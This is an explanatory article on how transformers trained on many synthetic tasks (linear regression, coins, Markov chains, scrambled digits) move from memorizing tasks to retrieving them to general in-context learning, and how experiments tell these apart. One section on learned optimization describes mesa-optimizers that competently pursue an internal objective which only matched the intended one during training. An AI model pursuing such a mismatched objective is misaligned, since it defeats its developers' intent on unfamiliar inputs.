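# Between memorizing training tasks and learning a general algorithm: what neural networks do at intermediate task diversity

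## What a network can learn from many training tasks

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data, and the weights usually stay fixed afterward. In this classical picture, all learning happens in the weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on the trajectories of one dynamical system. The network learns that system's regularities, and its forecasts typically get worse when it receives a trajectory from a different system.

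Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can also adapt while their weights stay fixed. Given the word pairs "hello, bonjour" and "thank you, merci" and then the single word "goodbye", a language model will supply the French for goodbye. The examples a network reads before making a prediction are its context, and in-context learning means that its predictions improve as the context grows, with no change to the weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an inner loop of adaptation that emerges from an outer loop, the slow adjustment of the weights over many contexts. The paper counts as in-context learning any case where the best predictor with access to earlier observations beats the best predictor that sees only the current observation and its position. This definition covers both working out something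 new and recognizing something already learned. A model that has read a great deal of French may need the two word pairs only to identify the task as translation into French.

Experiments on synthetic tasks try to distinguish recognizing a training task from working out a task from its examples. A task here is one hidden rule that generates the data in a sequence. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, where the hidden rule is a vector *w* of eight numbers. Each input *x* is also eight numbers, drawn from a normal distribution. The target *y* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of *w* and *x*, plus some noise. A sequence holds up to 16 pairs of *x* and *y*, all made with the same *w*, and the network must predict each *y* from its *x* and the pairs before it. The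 researchers fix a pool of vectors before training, and each training sequence uses one vector drawn at random from that pool, with fresh inputs and noise.

A standard run had 500,000 training steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences. With a pool of 1,024 vectors, each vector would appear in about 125,000 of them. Training therefore almost never repeats a sequence, but it repeats each task many times. The size of the pool is the task count, which most papers call task diversity. Vectors in the pool are seen tasks, and a new vector from the same source is a held-out task. Other groups keep this design and change the rule. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also uses urns with different mixtures of balls, while Gibson and colleagues used Markov chains, processes that move among a few states with fixed probabilities.

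### Four strategies

The strategies that such a network can learn differ in whether its predictions improve as it sees more examples and whether it works on tasks outside the training set. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) names the four combinations.

| | Works on seen tasks only | Works on held-out tasks too |
|---|---|---|
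| **Does not improve with examples** | Task memorization | Zero-shot generalization |
| **Improves with examples** | Task identification | General-purpose learning |

Under task memorization, or pure memorization, the network does well on training tasks from the first query and does not improve with more examples. Under task identification, also called task retrieval, it uses the examples to identify which training task it is facing, then applies the stored solution. It improves as it sees more examples but fails on tasks unlike those it was trained on. A general-purpose learner also improves with examples on held-out tasks. In zero-shot generalization, the network solves a new task without examples, which is possible only if the input specifies the task or one rule fits all tasks.

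One advantage of the scheme is that an experimenter can apply it without examining the network's internals. Kirsch and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of the first prediction in a sequence from that of the last, for both seen and unseen tasks. By this measure, their transformers moved from memorization through identification to general learning as the number of tasks grew. However, the answers to both questions can be a matter of degree, so the boundaries between the categories are not sharp.

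Retrieval also requires more storage than general learning. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, each Markov chain has ten states, so its table of transition probabilities has 90 free entries. A network that retrieves has to store a table for every chain, or 90,000 numbers for a thousand chains. A network that counts which state followed which in the context stores none of them. However, Gibson and colleagues point out that retrieval needs a shorter sequence to predict well.

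### Priors, posteriors and the strategies in between

While the context is short, several training tasks may fit it, and a network that retrieves them has to combine them. Probability theory gives a way to weight them. Each task has a prior, which is how plausible it is before any evidence, and a posterior, which is how plausible it is afterwards. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability that the task gives to the evidence, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the tasks add up to one.

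Suppose a network trains equally often on two coins, one that lands heads 80 percent of the time and one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. Three heads in a row have probability 0.512 with the first coin and 0.027 with the second, so the posterior probability of the first coin is about 0.95. The best forecast for another head averages the two coins with these weights, which gives about 0.775. After twenty heads in a row, the forecast is about 0.8, and it can't go higher because neither coin lands heads more often than that. A predictor with a uniform prior over all possible coins would instead give another head a probability of 21/22. Experimenters build two predictors in this way to compare with the network, a retrieval predictor with a prior over the training tasks and a general predictor with a prior over every task the source can produce.

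No forecaster does better on the training data than the one that knows the two coins. Turnbull and Simon (2026) stress in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that this makes general learning rather odd. The best solution to the training problem attributes every context to one or a few plausible training tasks, yet networks often solve tasks that were never in the training pool.

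There are many possibilities between retrieving solutions to training tasks and learning a general algorithm. Even retrieval can extend somewhat beyond the training tasks if the network averages stored solutions, since a mixture of several may be closer to a held-out task than any single one is. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found such mixtures inside small transformers. Each seen task had its own direction in the networks' internal activations, called a task vector. When the context was short, the activations contained a weighted blend of these vectors. A network that kept blending for held-out tasks would in effect interpolate between the tasks it had seen.

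Other candidates combine retrieval with general learning. Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as an average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on the task count and the length of training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor stored in the weights and one that works from the context. Yan and colleagues report that both modes can coexist in one network, where held-out tasks lie in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. Turnbull and Simon instead find stages in kernel machines, which are simpler learners that can be analyzed exactly. As the training data grow, the learner first answers with the average training task, then comes close to the general solution, and finally drifts towards the nearest training task.

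A network may also use only part of the evidence. In a Markov chain, it can use how often each state occurs and ignore the order, or it can track which state follows which. Gibson and colleagues observed both retrieval and general learning in a cruder form, based on state frequencies, and a finer form, based on transitions.

### When the input gives the task away

The range of strategies starts at different points in different set-ups. Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the pixels with its own random projection and shuffles the ten labels in its own way. If there are few tasks, a single scrambled image can be enough to identify the task, and hence which labels apply. Pure memorization is clearly possible in this set-up, because an ordinary classifier that received one image at a time, with no context, could fit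 many tasks at once. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, had described this as the memorization problem in meta-learning, which trains systems to learn new tasks from a few examples. In one of their experiments, a network must predict the orientation of an object in an image, measured from a reference pose that differs from object to object. The network needs the examples when the object is unfamiliar, because a single image doesn't determine the reference pose. But with only 50 training objects, it can memorize their reference poses, recognize the object and ignore the examples. They formally define complete memorization as the case where the examples *D* carry no information about the prediction *ŷ*\* given the test input *x*\* and the weights *θ*: I(*ŷ*\*; *D* | *x*\*, *θ*) = 0.

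This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network can handle new images of the training objects and fails only when the object is new. Yin and colleagues tested two common methods on 15 new objects. MAML, which adapts the weights by gradient steps on the examples, had a mean squared error of 5.39. Conditional neural processes, which compress the examples into a summary and leave the weights unchanged, had an error of 8.48. Penalizing the information in the weights that do not help process the examples pushed both methods to rely on the examples, and the errors fell to 2.26 and 2.89. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, reduced the error of conditional neural processes only to 6.86.

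A simpler defence, where the domain allows it, is to make the tasks contradict one another. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, illustrate this with two tasks, one that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that does the reverse. No fixed function solves both, so the network has to use the examples. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they found that shuffling the labels within otherwise unchanged tasks raised MAML's accuracy on new classes from 30 to 43 percent. When Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, MAML's accuracy with 20 classes and one example of each was 7.8 percent, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Their penalty raised it to 83.3 percent.

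Networks do not always memorize when they can. In an easier Omniglot test with five classes and fixed labels, all of Rajendran and colleagues' models reached 98 percent accuracy with early stopping. The researchers also distinguished memorization from "learner overfitting", in which the system uses the examples but succeeds only on the training tasks. This distinction is very similar to the one between pure memorization and task retrieval.

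In the regression experiments, inputs come from the same normal distribution whatever the task, so an input without examples gives no information about *w*. Raventós and colleagues derive that the best guess without examples is the average of all vectors in the pool. In a large pool scattered around zero, that average is near zero and of little use. A network must therefore use the context to do well even on seen tasks. Except in the trivial case of a single task, the least general useful strategy is retrieval.

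### Two meanings of "memorizing"

Current terminology tends to hide this difference. Wurgaft and colleagues call a predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks a "memorizing predictor", Turnbull and Simon write of the "memorizing solution", and Gibson and colleagues say "memorization" when a network identifies the active chain and retrieves its transition probabilities. In regression, urns and Markov chains, however, the network still needs the examples in its context to choose among the tasks it has memorized, which is task identification in the scheme of Kirsch and colleagues.

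The same name also covers pure memorization in one of the settings that Wurgaft and colleagues study. In that setting, a sequence shows noisy items with their labels, 0 or 1, and ends with an unlabeled item. Each "task" is a single item-label pair. A network that has stored every pair can label the last item from that item alone, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that this predictor "completely ignores the context". Earlier work on classification, including *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), calls this in-weights learning and contrasts it with in-context learning. With fixed labels, both strategies give the same answer on the training data. One way to test for stored labels is to present sequences in which the queried item does not appear earlier, so the network has no label to copy.

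For language models, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes "task recognition" from "task learning". It defines recognition narrowly, as inferring the task from the inputs and the labels taken separately. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment classification even if the labels are attached to the wrong reviews. Retrieval in regression could not work this way, because nearly all the information about *w* is in how inputs and targets are paired.

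### The link to learned optimization

Alignment researchers also care which strategy a network uses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term mesa-optimizers for networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on an internal objective. On familiar tasks, a mesa-optimizer may behave just like a network that looks up stored solutions, because whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. On unfamiliar tasks, it may competently pursue an objective that only happened to match the intended one during training. Hubinger and colleagues expected diverse training to favour search and illustrated why with a toy model. Suppose training supplies a total optimization power *P* for *N* situations that each need a different policy. Using *f*(*x*) of it produces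 a network that can do *x* units of optimization itself in any situation, and the rest is divided among the *N* situations. Each situation then receives (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*, and as *N* grows the first term shrinks and *x* dominates. This resembles a prediction about task count, but a general learner in the synthetic experiments need not be a mesa-optimizer. For example, a network can count transitions in a Markov chain without searching or representing an objective.

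## How experiments tell retrieval from general learning

A predictor that retrieves stored solutions and one that applies a general procedure make nearly the same predictions on many inputs. Comparing a trained network with these two predictors is therefore informative only on inputs where they disagree.

### Two forecasts for the same coin

Suppose the seen tasks are two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The retrieval predictor gives each coin a prior of one half and rules out all others. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, because 0.8 is four times 0.2, and each tail divides them by four. After 6 heads in 10 flips there are two more heads than tails, so the odds are 16 to 1. The forecast for another head is then 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

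The general predictor starts from a uniform prior over all possible coins. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it predicts heads with probability (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 6 heads in 10 flips, that is 7/12, or about 0.58.

| Flips so far | Retrieval predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

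If a held-out coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, more flips bring the general forecast closer to the truth. The retrieval forecast settles at 0.80, which is further from the truth than a guess of 0.5. More flips also make the retrieval predictor assign more probability to the wrong coin. After 60 heads in 100 flips, its odds in favour of the 0.8 coin over the other seen coin are more than a trillion to one, although the coin being flipped is neither of them.

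Retrieval predicts a seen coin better than the general predictor does. After 8 heads in 10 flips, its forecast is already 0.80, while the general predictor's is still 0.75 and needs many more flips to catch up. Each predictor is Bayes-optimal for the tasks in its own prior, which means no other predictor has a lower expected error on those tasks.

### The regression experiment

Raventós and colleagues made this comparison for transformers trained on linear regression, where each task is a vector *w* of eight numbers. The tasks come from a standard normal distribution, so each entry of *w* has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the targets has variance σ² = 0.25. Both ideal predictors make their forecast for a new input *x* by multiplying *x* by an estimate *ŵ* of the hidden vector, but they form the estimate differently.

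The retrieval predictor, which the regression papers call dMMSE (for "discrete minimum mean squared error"), averages the vectors in the training pool:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−*E*ₗ/2σ²)

Here *E*ᵢ is the pool vector *w*ᵢ's total squared error on the examples so far. With a noise variance of 0.25, each extra unit of squared error divides a vector's share of the average by about 7.4. For the same input, two random vectors from the source typically give targets that differ by about 4, while the noise is typically about 0.5. A few examples are therefore usually enough to single out one vector, even from a large pool.

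The general predictor is ridge regression:

*ŵ* = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ*y*

The matrix X holds the example inputs, one per row, *y* lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This estimate minimizes the squared errors on the examples plus σ² times the sum of the squared entries of *ŵ*. The added term comes from the normal prior, which makes small entries more plausible than large ones. It also makes the estimate unique when there are fewer than eight examples, too few to determine eight unknowns. The formula does not include the training pool.

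The retrieval and ridge estimates can be far apart, as an example with one unknown instead of eight shows. Suppose the pool contains only the slopes −1 and 2, and the context holds a single example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The squared errors of the two slopes are 4 and 1, so the slope 2 receives 99.8 percent of the weight and the retrieval estimate is about 1.99. The ridge estimate is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

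Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on task pools of different sizes and tested it on new sequences from both seen and held-out tasks. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the network's error closely tracked the retrieval predictor's, which was close to the lowest possible on seen tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on held-out ones. With more tasks, the network moved away from the retrieval predictor and toward ridge regression on both tests. It became much better than the retrieval predictor on held-out tasks, but no longer reached the lowest possible training error.

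The researchers then raised the number of sequences per training step from 256 to 512 and 1,024 at each task count, so that the network saw each task more often. From 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, this made the predictions less like ridge, as one would expect if seeing each task more often favours retrieval. But beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), it made them more like ridge, on both seen and held-out tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold.

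This threshold is the task count at which the effect of more data changes direction. The network first did better than retrieval on held-out tasks at far smaller counts. In the middle range, between about 64 tasks and the threshold, the network matched neither predictor closely.

The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold of the larger transformer. Increasing the length of *w* from 8 to 16 and then 32 raised the threshold from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶. A source with a Laplace distribution gave a threshold in the same range as one with a normal distribution.

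### When the references agree

A network that matches ridge at a very high task count may also match the retrieval predictor, so it may have moved toward ridge only because the retrieval predictor did. Suppose the seen coins are 99 coins with heads probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. After 6 heads in 10 flips, the retrieval and general forecasts are both 0.58, because the seen coins closely approximate the full source of coins. For regression, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the retrieval estimate for any fixed context approaches the ridge estimate as the task count goes to infinity.

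Retrieval doesn't account for the result in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues. At the threshold, the retrieval predictor was still considerably worse than ridge on held-out tasks, while the network was about as good as ridge. They also trained on 2²⁰ tasks, about a million, with vectors of different lengths. Tasks in the pool are farther apart when the vectors are longer, and the retrieval predictor's predictions differed more from ridge's as the length grew. The network's predictions stayed close to ridge's at every length.

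The task count at which the retrieval and ridge references converge matters more for simpler learners. Turnbull and Simon repeated the sweep over task counts with a random features network, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. On held-out tasks, its error followed the retrieval predictor's up to 4 tasks and kept moving toward ridge's until about 64. At high task counts, the errors of the network and both references converged.

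They also trained such a network on only four tasks, each a vector of three numbers, chosen to average zero and spread equally in all directions. The network solved held-out tasks almost perfectly. The number of tasks is therefore partly a proxy for how well the pool represents the source, since a random pool usually has to be large to represent it well.

On seen tasks, the two reference predictors also become more alike as the context grows, because the general predictor eventually infers from the examples what the retrieval predictor has stored. Carroll and colleagues point out that in regression the two differ most at the start of a sequence, especially before there are as many examples as unknowns. For Markov chains the gap closes much later. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains, the retrieval predictor is close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the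 general predictor becomes comparable only at around 10,000. Their standard training sequences had 256 states, so the two strategies were still easy to tell apart. On a held-out task, a long context makes the two easier to distinguish because it exposes the retrieval predictor's mistake, as with the 0.6 coin.

### Loss on seen and held-out tasks

The simplest measurement is the loss, the network's average error, on seen and held-out tasks. Held-out loss usually distinguishes retrieval from general learning better, because both strategies do well on seen tasks. The small difference between them on seen tasks may be hard to detect when there are many training tasks.

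Loss is harder to interpret when it falls between the values of the two references. The network might average the two strategies, use each in different contexts, or use only the general strategy but carry it out poorly. Turnbull and Simon's networks did not quite reach the error of ridge regression even at high task counts, which the researchers attribute partly to the limited length of the training contexts. From the loss alone, a reader might mistake such a shortfall for leftover retrieval.

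Changes in the loss during training can give further evidence. Gibson and colleagues found that the loss often stayed near the value of one reference for a while before dropping to that of another. A plateau at a predicted value is harder to explain as a coincidence than a single intermediate value at the end of training. But the loss measures only average error, and two networks with the same average error can make different predictions.

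### Distance to each reference

A more direct test compares the network's predictions with those of the two references. Raventós and colleagues gave the network and each reference the same contexts, squared the difference between their predictions, and averaged over all positions in the sequence. They did this separately for seen and held-out tasks, which gave four distances.

Two of these distances give the same information as the loss. For squared error, a network's expected loss is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor plus the mean squared distance between the network and that predictor. The distance to the retrieval predictor on seen tasks is therefore the network's excess loss, as is the distance to ridge on held-out tasks. The other pairings of predictor and task set give new information. If a network is close to ridge on seen tasks, where ridge is not the best predictor, training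 error alone doesn't explain the match. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold, more data also reduced the distance to ridge on seen tasks.

For predictions that are probabilities, researchers usually replace squared differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with four references, a frequency-based and a transition-based version of each strategy. For each reference, they computed the divergence over a whole sequence, and gave seen and held-out chains equal weight:

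*D* = ½ (average divergence on seen chains) + ½ (average divergence on held-out chains)

A small distance to a reference does not always identify one strategy, so one also has to know how far apart the references are. With many chains, networks early in training appeared similar to both the general predictor based on state frequencies and its retrieval counterpart. Gibson and colleagues explain that both references were themselves close to a uniform forecast over the ten states. A network with a nearly uniform output would therefore be close to both, whatever it was computing.

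A large distance can also be misleading. In one variation, Gibson and colleagues used chains in which most transitions were rare. The training loss indicated that the network had reached the retrieval strategy based on transitions, but the distance was still large. The researchers suspect this happened because the ideal retrieval predictor makes extreme predictions on held-out chains.

For example, if the seen coins land heads with probability 0.01 and 0.99, the retrieval forecast is about 0.99 after 51 heads in 100 flips and about 0.01 after 49. A network that retrieved in the same way but miscounted by two heads could give the opposite forecast and appear very far from the reference. Seen coins almost never produce such close counts, so the same network would still have an excellent training loss.

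Gibson and colleagues therefore also measured the network's attention, which determines how much information a transformer draws from each earlier position in a sequence. A general learner that counts transitions needs to find earlier occurrences of the current state and identify what followed them. The retrieving networks instead spread their second-layer attention over much of the sequence. This is a difference in computation, so it can distinguish strategies even when their predictions agree.

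Carroll and colleagues used another method, which does not require choosing the references in advance. They included one task in every training pool and used a fixed set of 512 sequences from it. At many points during training, they recorded each network's predictions on these sequences as one long list of numbers. They then applied principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists varied most.

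When they placed the two ideal predictors in the same space afterwards, the second of these directions corresponded to the difference between retrieval and ridge. This is good evidence that the contrast is present in the networks' behaviour and does not come only from the choice of predictors to compare them with. But the first two directions together accounted for only 27.5 percent of the variation, so a two-dimensional map of the networks' development leaves out most of it. The map also covers only one seen task, so it can't show how the networks treat held-out tasks.

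### Improvement within a sequence

Averaging the loss over a whole sequence hides how quickly a network learns from its context. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) instead compares the loss at each position. Each task, called a topic, is a fixed set of probabilities for *K* symbols, and a sequence consists of independent draws from one topic. After *t* draws, the general predictor assigns probability (*c* + 1)/(*t* + *K*) to a symbol that has occurred *c* times. With *K* = 2, this is the coin formula.

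The losses of the two predictors fall at very different rates as the context grows. The context length the retrieval predictor needs to identify one of *D* seen topics grows only with the logarithm of *D*, so going from 32 topics to 8,192 multiplies it by about 2.6. Each draw shrinks the remaining uncertainty by a roughly constant factor, so its loss approaches the minimum exponentially.

With *K* symbols, the general predictor has to estimate *K* − 1 probabilities. After *t* draws, where *t* is much larger than *K*, its loss exceeds the minimum by about (*K* − 1)/(2*t*) nats. With 64 symbols, the excess is still about 0.05 nats after 640 draws. A long, slow decline in loss therefore points to general learning, while a steep early drop followed by a flat line points to retrieval.

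Cagnetta and Christensen found both shapes in small transformers trained with 64 symbols and sequences of 128 draws. With 32 topics, the network's losses on seen topics matched the retrieval predictor's at each position, and on held-out topics it did worse than a uniform guess over all 64 symbols. With 8,192 topics, its losses followed the general predictor's on both seen and held-out topics. The match on seen topics is informative because a network that had stored those topics could have done better early in the sequence.

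A single number for improvement, such as the last accuracy minus the first, loses the information in the shape of the accuracy curve. Whether improvement on held-out tasks shows general learning depends on which tasks the experimenter holds out.

When the seen coins land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, the retrieval forecast for a held-out coin at 0.75 starts at 0.5 and moves to about 0.8. The forecast improves a lot without any general learning, because a seen coin happens to be close. For the 0.6 coin, the same predictor gets worse as the context grows. A fair test averages the error over many held-out tasks and compares the resulting curve with the general predictor's, rather than only checking whether the error falls.

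### Relative distance

With two distances for every network, it is tempting to combine them into one score. Wurgaft and colleagues do this with a relative distance. If *h* is the network, G the general predictor, M the retrieval predictor and *d* a measure of distance between predictions, then

*r* = (*d*(*h*, G) − *d*(*h*, M)) / *d*(G, M), and relative distance = (*r* + 1)/2

The score is 0 if the network matches the general predictor and 1 if it matches the retrieval predictor. It makes large experiments easy to survey because a plot can show the result for each combination of task count and training time as one colour. Wurgaft and colleagues used it this way for urn, regression and classification tasks. They also used it to test their account, in which the network's output is an average of the two predictors' outputs.

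But a network can score one half without averaging anything. For example, two contexts from held-out coins might have 60 and 40 heads in 100 flips each. The general forecasts are then about 0.6 and 0.4, and the retrieval forecasts are 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the scores of four imaginary networks, where *d* is the straight-line distance between pairs of forecasts.

| Network | Its two forecasts | Distance to general | Distance to retrieval | Relative distance | Distance to the matching average |
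|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the references equally | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrieves in one context only | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Resembles neither reference | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Ignores the flips | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.14 |

Any predictor equally far from both references gets a score of one half, no matter how far it is from them. A network that has learned nothing can get the same score as a perfect general learner, because the general forecasts lie between 0.5 and the retrieval forecasts. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the network lies on a line between the two references. When it does not, the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 for some choices of *d*. They give the example of networks that predict a constant early in regression training, and they clip such scores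 to 0 or 1.

The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which Wurgaft and colleagues also use. They average the two references, using the relative distance as the weight, and measure how far the network is from that average. In their experiments, this gap was large at the start of training but soon became small. They apply their account only after the gap has fallen close to its minimum. In regression, for example, the gap must be above the minimum by no more than 10 percent of the range between the smallest and largest gaps.

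This check would expose the last three networks in the table. It is weaker when the references are close together, because a network near both is then also near every average of them. It also can't rule out a third strategy whose predictions fall between the references, such as retrieval with a blurred prior around each stored task, so any such strategy needs to be tested separately.

The choice between absolute and relative distance can reverse a conclusion. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training brings the network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues say their regression results refute this. With 256 or 512 tasks, their networks kept generalizing well over 100,000 training steps, but the relative distance kept rising toward the value for the retrieval predictor.

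The absolute distances show that both descriptions can be true of the same network, which was approaching both references but approaching the retrieval predictor faster. Suppose the references are 0.15 apart, and the network's distance to ridge falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance to the retrieval predictor falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The network has become more like ridge, yet its relative distance has risen from 0.17 to 0.30. Dividing by *d*(G, M) also magnifies small differences at high task counts, where the references are close together. A rise in relative distance at those task counts can reflect a change in predictions that would hardly affect the network's error on held-out tasks.

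## The view that networks recognize a seen task and retrieve its solution

The simplest account of intermediate task diversity is that a network still relies on stored solutions and uses the context only to find the right one. As the number of tasks grows, a single input is no longer enough to identify the task, so the network needs several examples, but it does not need a new procedure. The evidence comes from the accuracy of networks trained on different numbers of tasks and from the internal circuits of networks that retrieve stored solutions.

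### Three phases with scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks by scrambling the pixels and labels of MNIST digits. Each sequence held 100 labelled images from one task, and the network had to predict each label before seeing it.

They trained separate networks on different numbers of tasks. For each network, they measured the gain in accuracy within a sequence on a seen task, on a new scrambling of the digits, and on a scrambling of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The test images were always new, so even on a seen task the network could not recall an image and its label. The results fell into three phases as the number of tasks rose.

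| Phase | Gain on a seen task | Gain on newly scrambled digits | Gain on scrambled clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | No | No | No |
| Task identification | Yes | No | No |
| General learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first phase, the networks are already accurate on the first image of a seen task. The evidence for retrieval comes from the second phase, in which examples improve accuracy on seen tasks but not on newly scrambled digits. The gain means that the networks use the examples, but the examples help only with tasks the networks have stored. Even a poor general procedure should produce some gain on newly scrambled digits.

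General learning required at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network. Kirsch and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer 32 times at each of several task counts, with different random seeds. Almost all the final training losses fell into one of two clusters. In the memorizing cluster, the loss rose with the task count, since it is harder for a network of fixed size to store or identify more tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs began to reach a lower loss and to generalize, and at higher counts all of them did. Runs near the transition therefore usually either memorized or generalized, with few in between. But when the training images were clothing instead of digits, the loss on new tasks fell much more smoothly as the task count grew.

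A network may also fail on new tasks because it has learned little so far. With 2¹⁶ tasks, the training loss stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps before it dropped. During this plateau, the network learned small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose slightly. Larger batches shortened the plateau and more tasks lengthened it, so some networks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. But a network on the plateau would also improve little on seen tasks, so the plateau does not explain the second phase.

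Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network has stored solutions, or how it selects one. They have to look inside the network, which is easier when the task is simpler than classifying images.

### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states each. They found that four strategies could account for the networks' predictions. A network can either retrieve a chain seen in training or estimate the probabilities from the context alone, and it can base either approach on how often each state occurs or on which state follows which. To test whether a network used the order of the states, they shuffled its context, which keeps the frequency of each state but destroys the information about transitions.

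Gibson and colleagues adopted this design and asked how the networks carry out each strategy. They trained on *K* chains, with *K* between 8 and 1,024, and drew each chain's transition probabilities uniformly from all possible ones. Each of the network's two layers is an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions in the sequence, while the MLP processes each position separately. Gibson and colleagues call the retrieval strategies 1-Mem and 2-Mem and the general ones 1-Gen and 2-Gen, where 1 stands for the frequencies of single states and 2 for those of neighbouring pairs.

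A smaller case shows how the four differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two seen chains. The "sticky" chain stays in its current state 90 percent of the time, and the "alternating" chain leaves it 90 percent of the time. The context A A A A B contains three repeats and one change. These transitions have probability 0.9³ × 0.1 under the sticky chain and 0.1³ × 0.9 under the alternating chain, so the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the sticky chain.

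| Strategy | Basis of the forecast | Probability that the next state is B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often B occurs in the context: (1 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.29 |
| 2-Gen | How often B has followed B: (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) | 0.50 |
| 1-Mem | The seen chains, weighted by how well they fit the state frequencies | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | The seen chains, weighted by how well they fit the transitions: 81/82 × 0.9 + 1/82 × 0.1 | 0.89 |

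1-Mem cannot tell the two chains apart here, because both spend half their time in each state. 2-Gen has no data to predict from, since nothing has followed B yet. Only 2-Mem gives a confident and well-founded prediction. It identifies the chain from the transitions out of A, then looks up the probabilities for B in the stored table. Retrieval can therefore fill in parts of a task that have not yet appeared in the context.

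Nearly all of Gibson and colleagues' networks began with 1-Gen. With few chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, while with many chains they jumped to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number of chains, they reached 2-Gen first but later drifted into 2-Mem, which suggests that long training leads to retrieval in this range. The four strategies also appeared when the researchers varied the architecture and the data, except in a one-layer network, which never learned to use pairs.

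### The task recognition head

In a transformer, each position in the sequence has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. This lets researchers treat the network as a graph in which earlier blocks feed later ones. Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections with the largest effects, then cut all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

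They found the circuit for 2-Mem in a network trained on 32 chains. The first attention block brings the previous state to each position, so that the position holds a pair of neighbouring states. The first MLP encodes this pair as a vector *λ*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ). The second attention block spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the encoded pairs:

*φ* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *λ*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ)

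The second MLP then combines this average with the current state *s*ₙ to produce the forecast:

*π̂* = *ψ*(*s*ₙ, *φ*)

Gibson and colleagues call *φ* a task vector and the whole circuit a task recognition head. The average identifies the chain, and the weights of the second MLP hold the chains' transition probabilities.

For the sticky and alternating chains, a single number can encode each pair. Let *λ* be +1 when the pair's two states match and −1 when they differ. In A A A A B, the four pairs give +1, +1, +1 and −1, so *φ* is 0.5. In a long sequence, *φ* settles near 0.8 for the sticky chain and near −0.8 for the alternating one. The second MLP only has to learn to apply the sticky chain's probabilities when *φ* is clearly positive and the alternating chain's when it is clearly negative.

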